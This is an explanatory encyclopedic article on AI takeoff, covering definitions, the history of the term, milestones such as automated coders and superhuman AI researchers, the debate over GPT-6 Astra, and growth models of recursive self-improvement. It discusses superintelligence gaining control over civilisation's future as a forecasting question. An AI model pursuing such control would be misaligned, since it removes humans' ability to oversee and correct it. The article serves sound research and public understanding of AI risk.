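# AI takeoff: the transition from human-level artificial general intelligence to superintelligence

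## What AI takeoff means

AI takeoff is the hypothetical process by which artificial intelligence goes from a starting threshold, usually human-level ability, to superintelligence able to control the future of civilisation. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether it will happen and what would drive it, but they argue most about how long it would take, because that determines how much time anyone has to notice a problem and act. A takeoff lasting thirty years would span several governments and whole research careers, while one lasting three weeks might be over before a parliamentary committee could meet to discuss it.

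This wording follows the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The wiki defines takeoff as "the process of an Artificial General Intelligence going from a certain threshold of capability" to being superintelligent and "capable enough to control the fate of civilization". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work at human level. The *AI Takeoff* page on LessWrong, an older and broader discussion site, defines takeoff with the same sentence.

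The definition has a starting threshold, a process and an endpoint, and each is less precise than it looks. People often take the threshold to be human level, but they mean different things by that. The definition specifies almost nothing about the process, neither its speed nor its mechanism. The endpoint combines superintelligence with the capacity to control what happens to civilisation, but a system could be superintelligent without having that control, for example if it had no way of acting outside its own computer.

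LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* once defined takeoff as "a point in the future" at which AGI gains great power, most likely through recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes to the research that produces better AI. A later edit, shown in the Alignment Forum's revision history, redefined takeoff as a process.

The old definition of takeoff as a point in time never fitted how people used the word, because a point has no duration and so can't be fast or slow. Two sentences later, the page that gave this definition divided takeoffs by speed into "soft" ones, which last years or decades, and "hard" ones, which last minutes, days or months. Takeoff can have a speed if it is a process, but measuring its length requires naming where it begins and ends. Two writers can agree on what AI will be able to do in every future year and still report takeoffs of different lengths because one of them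 counts from a later starting point.

The edit also removed recursive self-improvement from the opening sentence, so the definition now includes a takeoff driven entirely by human researchers. The current page still describes a soft takeoff as an AGI that would "self-improve" over years or decades, and the definition still refers to "an" AGI, as though a single system went through the whole transition. A succession of models from several companies, each somewhat better than the last, seems at least as likely, and the word "process" is broad enough to include it.

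### Takeoff and timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. Takeoff is the period between two milestones, human-level AGI and superintelligence. Someone can expect AGI to arrive soon and takeoff to be long, or the reverse.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small mathematical model. Capability runs from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of what the current style of research can reach. Burtsev put AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Progress gets harder near the limit, so without help from AI, its speed is proportional to the square of the remaining distance. Reaching capability x then takes 24 × x/(1 − x) years. Burtsev chose the 24 so that AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with recent expert surveys. By the same formula, superintelligence takes 96 years, so it arrives 72 years after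 AGI.

Burtsev then let AI speed up the research. Each gain in capability raises research productivity half a year later, and a single number sets the strength of the effect.

| | No feedback | Smooth scaling | Weak supercriticality | Transient takeoff | Rapid transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback strength | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Years to AGI | 24.00 | 21.35 | 12.90 | 8.40 | 4.50 |
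| Years to superintelligence | 96.00 | 74.13 | 24.73 | 11.08 | 4.95 |
| Interval (years) | 72.00 | 52.79 | 11.83 | 2.69 | 0.45 |

The strongest feedback brings AGI forward by about 19.5 years and superintelligence by about 91, which shortens the interval between them from 72 years to under half a year. Superintelligence moves more because feedback compounds as capability rises and has had more time to build up by then. Progress from AGI to superintelligence was also slower to begin with, so there were more years to cut.

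Burtsev stresses that these are scenario outputs, not forecasts. Nobody has directly measured the strength of the feedback or how quickly research gets harder. The positions of AGI and superintelligence on the scale are illustrative, and changing them affects the results considerably. If superintelligence is defined as 0.7 instead of 0.8, the no-feedback formula gives 56 years to reach it. The interval between AGI and superintelligence then falls from 72 years to 32, even though the assumptions about the AI and the research are the same.

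Further scenarios in the same paper show more clearly that a later AGI date can still lead to earlier superintelligence. Burtsev modelled several research groups that learn from one another. With intense global competition and slow exchange between rival blocs, AGI arrives after 8.97 years and superintelligence 4.45 years later. In an open research community with less total effort but quicker sharing, AGI takes 9.75 years, but the step from AGI to superintelligence takes only 2.82, so the open community reaches superintelligence first.

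### Neighbouring terms

When takeoff ends depends on how superintelligence is defined. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, since you can't hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used a stricter definition, requiring capabilities that far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole. AI would presumably surpass the best individuals before it surpassed humanity as a whole, so the same progress would count as a longer takeoff under their definition than under Bostrom's.

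Recursive self-improvement is a mechanism in which AI helps with the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then helps more. Some writers use the term to mean roughly a single program rewriting its own code. Burtsev treats it as a property of the whole research system, including the human researchers. On that view, a laboratory where people check and merge the AI's work can also be improving recursively.

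An intelligence explosion is the rapidly escalating growth in capability that such a loop might, but need not, produce. In Burtsev's model, small improvements lead to larger ones only when the research productivity they add outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress. Otherwise, AI still speeds up research, but each gain has a weaker effect than the last.

Singularity is the vaguest of these terms. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did most to spread it, explained the choice in slides for a conference talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005). He pointed to mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing necessarily becomes infinite, and to physics, where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Others used the word for accelerating technology in general, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *What is the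 singularity?*, was already complaining about this shift in meaning. The introductory site AISafety.info now describes the term as inconsistent and little used among people working on AI alignment.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that brings it about, and recursive self-improvement as the driver of that process. This distinction is useful, but many writers don't follow it. Muehlhauser and Salamon use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity. Without the words "fairly rapidly", their description is close to a definition of takeoff.

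Takeoff differs from all of these because it refers to the passage between two thresholds, whatever causes it and however long it lasts. So takeoff could happen without an explosion. In Burtsev's "smooth scaling" scenario, for example, AI helps with research but the help never becomes self-amplifying, and superintelligence still arrives 52.8 years after AGI. Even a large jump in capability might not need self-improvement. According to AISafety.info, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, long the best-known advocate of the explosion idea, now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce large jumps before self-improvement does.

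An intelligence explosion could also end before reaching superintelligence. Burtsev shows that if the returns from feedback stay bounded while research gets harder without limit, amplification must die out near the ceiling of a given research approach. If that ceiling is below the superintelligence threshold, capability surges and then stalls, and takeoff cannot be completed without a new approach. In the "weak supercriticality" scenario, the self-amplifying phase ends well before AGI, and so before takeoff starts. "Explosion" is a loose term for such a mild episode, but the scenario shows that self-amplification need not begin at human level or last until superintelligence.

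### Where the idea and the word came from

The idea of AI takeoff is decades older than the name. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine, he wrote, "is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

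Good's argument gives a reason to expect a chain of better machines, but little basis for predicting how long the chain would be or how fast it would progress. "Unquestionably" is also too strong, because even if a machine could design a better one, the improvement might be small and the next design might be harder. Good also starts with a machine that already surpasses every human at everything. By Bostrom's definition, that machine is more or less superintelligent before the explosion begins, so most of what people now call takeoff would already be over.

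Twenty years later, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff estimated how long the transition would take. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes several milestones, including a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science, a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and one with many times that capacity. Solomonoff estimated that it would take about ten years to get from the first of these to the second, mostly by building about ten thousand copies of the human-level machine as hardware got cheaper.

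For the rest he used two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, with 1 standing for its size at the start, and let x be the computing power a dollar buys. Spending at a rate R adds artificial researchers:

dc/dt = Rx

And the more researchers there are, the faster computing improves:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Solomonoff chose A so that a community of constant size 1 would double x every four years, which he took as the normal pace. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because the growth rate depends on the square of c, c grows faster than any exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date. If the machines needed to match the human community cost $100 million and spending is $10 million a year, that date is about 11 years away.

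Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down, and instead estimated hundredfold growth in those 11 years. Added to the earlier ten, that makes about 21 years from human level to something far beyond the scientific community. He was much less sure when this period would start, because it depended on a general theory of problem solving that might be anywhere from 1 to 50 years away. The 21-year period is a takeoff, though his essay never uses the word.

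According to the economist Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Vinge had been speaking about a coming singularity since the 1980s. Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. In September 1998 Hanson organised a debate about the concept on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for people with radical hopes for technology. The vocabulary of takeoff appears in that debate.

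On 12 September Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that enhancing human intelligence would have "a relatively long takeoff time", in contrast to AI, which he expected to get there first. Four days later Hanson forwarded a message to the list in which Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, sorted the possible futures into no singularity, "a hard takeoff" and "a soft takeoff". Vinge saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff if AI was the route. He thought a "very hard takeoff" through networks of many small processors was most likely, followed by the chance that nothing would happen because people never mastered complex software.

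The available evidence cannot settle whether either man was the first to use the word this way. These are the earliest documented uses found so far, but an older talk or email could easily exist. Vinge used the terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff without explaining them, which may mean his readers already knew them or only that the aviation metaphor was clear enough without explanation. In *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, daveshap claims that Yudkowsky coined "fast takeoff" in the early 2000s, which may be right about that exact phrase, though the concept was in circulation before then.

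The 1998 debate also included an early disagreement about speed. In one of the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Yudkowsky put the singularity "somewhere between one hour and one year" after the first AI with greater-than-human scientific ability. Hanson criticized an earlier sketch of Yudkowsky's, in which computer-based researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then in one, then in six months. Hanson pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930, but the time computers took to double in performance had not shortened to match. Yudkowsky answered that the sketch only illustrated positive feedback and was never meant as a technical argument. Hanson's point is also evidence against Solomonoff's second equation, which ties the pace of improvement directly to the number of researchers.

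Bostrom's 1998 paper separated the two questions more carefully than most. He used the brain's computing power to estimate when human-level AI might arrive, and argued separately that superintelligence would follow soon after, because AIs would help build better AIs, faster chips would speed up even an unimproved AI, and skills could be copied from one machine to another. In a 2005 postscript, he wrote that a human brain copied into a fast computer would at first only think faster, but that improving its architecture might then make it smarter too. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

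By 2001 "hard takeoff" had become closely associated with Yudkowsky. That December, in *how shall the singularity take off?*, Jones (2001) recalled Yudkowsky's remark about people "in denial of the hard-takeoff model of the singularity", and thought this model was perhaps the best known of all. A draft glossary from the same month, *TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS; input please* (2001), lists Yudkowsky's web pages of 1998 to 2001 as the source for "seed AI", an AI designed for recursive self-improvement. Vinge's 2005 slides defined the two kinds of takeoff by how long the transition takes, with a soft one taking years and a hard one perhaps under 100 hours. He added that the exact beginning and end of a soft takeoff might be debatable. Since Vinge was already treating takeoff as a process, the old wiki's "point in the future" looks more like a careless phrase than a rival theory.

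In these early discussions, "takeoff" referred to the singularity in general, and AI was only one way to reach it. The book-length debate between Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues has a chapter called "AI Go Foom" ("foom" is slang for a hard takeoff) and another on hard takeoff through brain emulation, which means running simulated human brains on computers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the word to a much wider readership. In the book, takeoff means the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, which can be slow, moderate or fast.

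## Where takeoff starts

Most writers start takeoff at human-level AI because designing AI is mental work. Researchers think of ways to train a better model, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results. While only people can do this, their pace limits how fast AI improves. An AI that did it equally well could join them, and because software is easy to copy, a company with one such AI could soon have thousands. To start this process, an AI only has to be as good at building AI as the people who do it now. In his 1965 argument, Good assumed a much more capable machine, one that surpassed everyone at every intellectual task.

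AI can also help with AI research before it reaches that level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, argues that the effects would probably be largest if AI could do all of AI research, but that partial help counts too. Their example is AI that selects or writes the training data for its successors, which they think is plausibly happening already. Anyone timing a takeoff therefore has to choose a starting point, because the loop has no obvious one.

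### Bostrom's baseline and crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the start of takeoff at the human baseline, his term for the intellectual ability of a representative adult who can use the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries. He fixed the baseline at roughly its 2014 level so that it would not rise with people's abilities. Otherwise, improvements in AI would raise the baseline too, because people now use AI as a technical aid.

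The baseline fits badly with the usual reason for choosing human level. A representative adult with an internet connection can't design a better neural network. An AI that equalled this person in every task could do a lot of office work but still contribute little to AI research. Another system might contribute a lot to that research despite being very bad at most of what adults do.

Bostrom also described a later point, the crossover, after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from work others do on it. He placed it somewhere within takeoff, so on his account people may still make most of the improvements early on.

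The crossover is closer to what worries people about takeoff, but it is hard to observe. Suppose a laboratory's progress would fall by 80% without its AI and by 70% without its human researchers. These figures add up to more than 100% because the AI and the researchers make each other more productive, so no fixed share of the progress can be credited to the AI alone. The crossover also comes later if "others" includes the engineers who design and manufacture the chips than if it includes only the laboratory's own staff.

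### Automating AI research

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, starts from the jobs inside an AI company. It separates coding from research taste, which means choosing good research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Its main milestones are:

- **Automated coder (AC):** an AI that can do all of the company's coding and replace its entire coding staff.
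- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** an AI that can do all of the company's AI research, with research taste that matches the best human researcher's.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

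The "AGI" dates in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) are for TED-AI, a far higher bar than Bostrom's representative adult.

Later posts describe the research milestones in terms of what a company would prefer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts AI as an automated coder once the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places SAR roughly at the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

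Read literally, these tests are easier to pass than the 2025 descriptions. A company passes if it would get more from the AI alone than from the people alone, even if the people still catch mistakes that the AI misses. So it could reach SAR while employing hundreds of useful human researchers. But the tests avoid the problem of dividing credit, because they compare two whole teams.

The automated coder is probably the easiest of these milestones to watch for, because coding leaves records and outsiders can test AI systems on programming tasks of increasing length. The AI Futures Project based its 2025 forecast of the milestone on such tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. But coding is only part of research. A company with unlimited automated coding may still have to wait for computing power to run its experiments, or may run the wrong ones, so reaching the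 milestone might speed up progress much less than its name suggests.

SAR comes closest to capturing why human level matters. But outsiders would struggle to observe it, because research taste is harder to test than coding and a company is unlikely to dismiss its researchers to test whether AI can replace them. SAR also covers only AI research. A system could be superb at running a laboratory but mediocre at law or military planning, so reaching SAR would be little direct evidence of AI's power over the rest of the world. The AI Futures Project describes its own method of estimating general ability from research ability as very rough.

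TED-AI covers those other fields, and people can check it one profession at a time by comparing the AI with human experts. But it comes late for a starting point. A few kinds of work that are especially hard for AI can delay it, and by the time AI masters them, it may have been running AI research for a year or more.

### Shares of tasks and economic growth

Takeoff can also be defined as starting when AI could automate a set share of cognitive tasks. Tom Davidson's 2023 model uses 20%. This definition includes the early period that SAR and TED-AI leave out, and it doesn't require researchers to decide whether a system is human-level. They can instead list the tasks people do at work and test AI on each one.

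The share of tasks AI can do depends heavily on how the tasks are listed. Splitting "write a report" into ten steps turns one entry into ten, which can change the share, as can weighting tasks by the wages people earn for them. The share also doesn't show which tasks AI can do. If the 20% consists of booking travel and summarising documents, AI will hardly affect AI research, but if it includes half of all programming, the effect could be large. Even when AI can do a task, it may take years to reach the firms that would use it.

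Under a definition based on economic growth, takeoff starts when AI visibly raises growth, for example by several percentage points a year. This definition is based only on AI's actual effects. Governments already publish growth figures, and a rise that large would be hard to dispute. But the figures appear months late, other things affect growth, and the figures would largely exclude the effects of an AI that a company kept for its own research. The threshold is also arbitrary. The AI Futures Project had a similar problem when it used AI companies' revenue as a rough guide to when AGI might arrive, because it was unclear what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

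### One history, several takeoffs

An invented example shows how much the choice of starting point matters. Suppose AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January of year 1. An automated coder arrives in January of year 3 and an automated AI researcher in January of year 4. By the middle of year 5, AI can do all cognitive work, and superintelligence arrives at the end of that year.

| Takeoff starts with | Start date | Length of takeoff |
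|---|---|---|
| 20% of cognitive tasks | January, year 1 | 5 years |
| Automated coder | January, year 3 | 3 years |
| Automated AI researcher | January, year 4 | 2 years |
| All cognitive work | Middle of year 5 | 6 months |

The longest of these takeoffs lasts ten times as long as the shortest. In January of year 4, a forecaster using the first definition would say that takeoff was three-fifths over, while one using the last would say that it hadn't begun. A government that was told takeoff would last five years, and assumed those years started with human-level AI, would greatly overestimate how long it had.

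If the automated coder arrived a year earlier and nothing else changed, takeoff measured from the automated coder would last four years instead of three, even though superintelligence would arrive on the same day. Faster early progress can therefore make takeoff longer.

The dates alone do not determine when Bostrom's crossover happens. It might fall between the automated coder and the automated researcher, or later if the chip engineers' work counts. A growth threshold could even place the start of takeoff after its end. If the leading company kept its best systems for internal research until the middle of year 5, and other firms then took a year to adopt them, growth might not pick up until after superintelligence had arrived.

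### Is there a moment of human level?

The example assumes that AI reaches each threshold on a definite date, but AI abilities are uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports lower scores on more ordinary work: 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with many steps.

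These percentages are on different scales, so 41.4% does not mean 41.4% of human ability. Still, a person who could solve those mathematics problems could usually learn the office work too, whereas an AI's ability at one task is a poor guide to its ability at another. If that continues, AI will be far better than people at most tasks by the time it matches them at the last few. No system would ever be merely human-level at everything, and a takeoff that started only when AI matched people at every task would start with a system already close to superintelligence.

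Some people doubt that there will be a clear threshold. According to 吴 (2026), *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to find a bend in the curve, even afterwards. 吴 adds that Google DeepMind avoids setting a single bar by grading AGI in five levels. Genewein and colleagues suggest that it may be more accurate to picture a series of transformative changes than a single step when AGI arrives.

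A threshold based only on research ability avoids much of this difficulty. An AI that can't drive a car or run a payroll department could still take over its own improvement, so its weaknesses matter only if they slow the research.

But AI's abilities are uneven within research too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check, and treats projects that need few new ideas as a separate category. Choosing a research direction needs new ideas, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. An AI could be superhuman at most of a researcher's daily work and still depend on people for the most important decisions. The preference test for SAR accounts for this unevenness because it compares the two teams' total output, so strengths can make up for weaknesses.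 This makes it a good definition, though it is hard to measure.

### Is human level too narrow to matter?

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point on a scale that covers all possible minds, and that people are wrong to picture them at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. An AI that improved steadily along the wider scale would seem stupid for a long time and then pass from the idiot to Einstein very quickly. *Introducing AI 2027*, the April 2025 post that presented the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, similarly describes an intelligence explosion that "plows through the human level" on its way to superintelligence.

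The width of the band of human ability doesn't determine how long AI takes to cross it, however. Chess programs took thirty years to go from first beating an ordinary player in a tournament, in 1967, to beating the world champion in a match, in 1997. Chess is a single skill, though, and progress in AI was slower then.

Even if the range of human intelligence is narrow, differences within it may matter a great deal. Einstein could do physics that the village idiot couldn't, and only a small fraction of people can do useful AI research. Yudkowsky's point that the range is narrow is a good reason not to expect AI to pause at human level. It is a weaker objection to dating the start of takeoff from there, because takeoff starts when AI can join the research, and that can happen within even a narrow human range.

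### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The argument about whether Astra is AGI shows how hard it is to settle such claims without a defined threshold. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

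Both men had reasons to be more careful. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Mondaq's *Special Edition*. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that he also wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". These descriptions are too vague to date the start of takeoff. Huang had recently told investors that AI had reached AGI "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point", according to TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough*.

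OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". According to Business Standard, OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra met this definition. Astra's score of 41.4% on automating workflows would make such a claim hard to defend.

Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which does not keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the same model scored 99.9% with software that does. The standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but a company that uses AI for research will give it whatever memory and tools help. Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to specify whether it applies to a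 model alone or to the model with its memory and tools.

Even the higher score would not settle whether Astra is AGI. Live Science reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" because the test's closed puzzles lack the complexity of the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field's claims, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks. He later judged that Astra met one or two of the ten criteria for AGI that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) rightly calls the list a proposal, not an accepted standard. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reserves the term AGI for a machine with the full range of human cognitive ability,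 according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*.

By November the debate had shifted to superintelligence. On 20 November, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers unsolved since 1859. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), which reported the exchange, noted that Musk had not said which model he meant or given specific evidence.

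LeCun's examples, driving and robotics, would not count against TED-AI, which concerns cognitive tasks, and they have even less bearing on whether AI can do AI research. Musk's example, a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would be an extraordinary mathematical achievement, but it would not show that AI far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work.

By Musk's account, AI had already reached the level where takeoff is supposed to end, while by Brockman's it had only recently reached the usual starting point. Lifland and colleagues, writing on 10 November, still expected SAR to come later, so a takeoff measured from SAR had not begun. All of them were discussing the AI of autumn 2026, but only Lifland and colleagues had given a test that a company could, in principle, apply to itself.

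## How AI could speed up its own improvement

If AI can do AI research, the improvements it finds make further research faster. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, each about as good as a human one. After six months, they find a way to run the same model on half the computing power. The laboratory can now run 2,000 AI researchers, all of whom can work on the next improvement. If they had instead made the model smarter, the laboratory would have 1,000 better researchers. Either way, it can do more research with the same chips.

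Even when AI is improving AI, progress accelerates only if the improvements don't get harder too quickly. If halving the cost again takes the same amount of work, 2,000 researchers finish in three months, and 4,000 then finish the third halving in six weeks. If each halving takes twice as much work as the last, the extra researchers only offset the extra work, and every round lasts six months. If it takes three times as much, progress slows, and the second round lasts nine months and the third more than thirteen.

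AI already does small parts of the work of improving AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists AI systems that have found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems. AI has also already become much cheaper to use. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better and faster model cost about $0.04. Human researchers did most of the work behind that 500-fold fall.

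### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom summed up the speed of takeoff in a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to improve the system by a given amount. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. As the system becomes more capable, it contributes more, and after a point called the crossover it contributes most of the effort. Its intelligence then rises faster and faster unless recalcitrance rises about as quickly as the effort does.

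The formula can't predict anything by itself, because neither quantity has an agreed unit. If progress were slow, anyone could say afterwards that recalcitrance must have been high. But the formula does separate two claims that people often confuse. Someone who expects AI to do most AI research soon is making a claim about optimisation power, and still has to explain why the remaining improvements won't be much harder to find.

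### The growth equation

Economists have a similar equation whose terms they can at least try to measure. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Ord describes how recent work applies it to AI. In this version, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and L is the amount of research labour:

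dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because some of them try the same ideas or spend time coordinating. β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size keeps improving the software by the same percentage every month. If it is 0.4, the team's monthly percentage gain falls by about a quarter each time A doubles.

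In Jones's original setting, the researchers are people, and their number grows slowly. With a fixed number of them and any β above 0, progress can't even stay exponential. Automated research is different because better software also means more researchers. If C is the computing power that a company devotes to AI research, then:

L = CA

Doubling either C or A doubles the research labour. With C held fixed, putting CA in place of L makes the growth of A proportional to:

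A^(1 + λ − β)

Doubling A now affects the next doubling in two ways. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies A's percentage growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, which divides that rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the next doubling takes less time than the last. The exponent λ therefore determines how much optimisation power each improvement adds, and β determines how much recalcitrance it adds.

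Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, but other writers use it for λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. From here on, "the exponent" means 1 + λ − β and r means λ/β. Both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but they can otherwise differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and r is 1.5. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the exponent is still 1.2, but r is 3.

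In the table's example, the first doubling of A always takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − exponent) times as long as the one before, and ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient.

| | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 1.0 | Exponent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling (months) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Tenth doubling (months) | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.9 |
| First five doublings together (months) | 23 | 30 | 40 |
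| All ten together (months) | 35 | 60 | 121 |

The highest and lowest exponents give times that differ by less than two months at the second doubling and by more than seven years by the tenth. At the second doubling, a laboratory with a rough measure of its own progress could easily mistake one exponent for the other.

Holding C fixed isolates the effect of software, but companies keep buying chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that each year the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these increase AI labour about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. The tenfold figure overstates the growth in A because part of the fall in cost comes from larger training runs, which need more chips.

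### Is r above 1?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If effort in some field doubled every year and efficiency doubled every ten months, r would be 1.2. This is hard to measure because hardly anyone kept records of effort or efficiency.

Chess is an exception. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates r from the development history of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update adds to its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

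Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding success), linear programming, and programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Its median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, though not by a statistically significant margin. For each field, it could only compare an average rate of improvement with the number of people publishing papers. Some of the measures also fit the model poorly. For example, the computer vision data measure the compute needed to train a system, whereas L = CA depends on the compute needed to run one.

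Epoch AI reasonably gave more weight to Stockfish because the Stockfish data are the best. But Stockfish's developers make progress by testing many small changes to a mature program, so research on language models may have quite different returns. Both kinds of research probably have higher returns than research in general, since the comparable figure for the whole US economy is only about 0.25 to 0.32.

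In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Epoch AI researchers Ho and Whitfill later tried to estimate r directly for language models, the case that matters most. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimate for language models was the highest, and its entire 90% range was above 1.

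Their second method used OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Their figures convert to yearly growth of about 3.7-fold in computing, 2.3-fold in staff and threefold in software efficiency. They gave computing a two-thirds weight in research input. If staff get the remaining third, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year and r is just below 1. The same field can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how one measures research input.

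Both methods miss research from elsewhere, such as residual connections, a technique that language models rely on and that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise r. But they also calculate that all their estimates of r could fall below 1 if experiments need computing power and its supply stays fixed.

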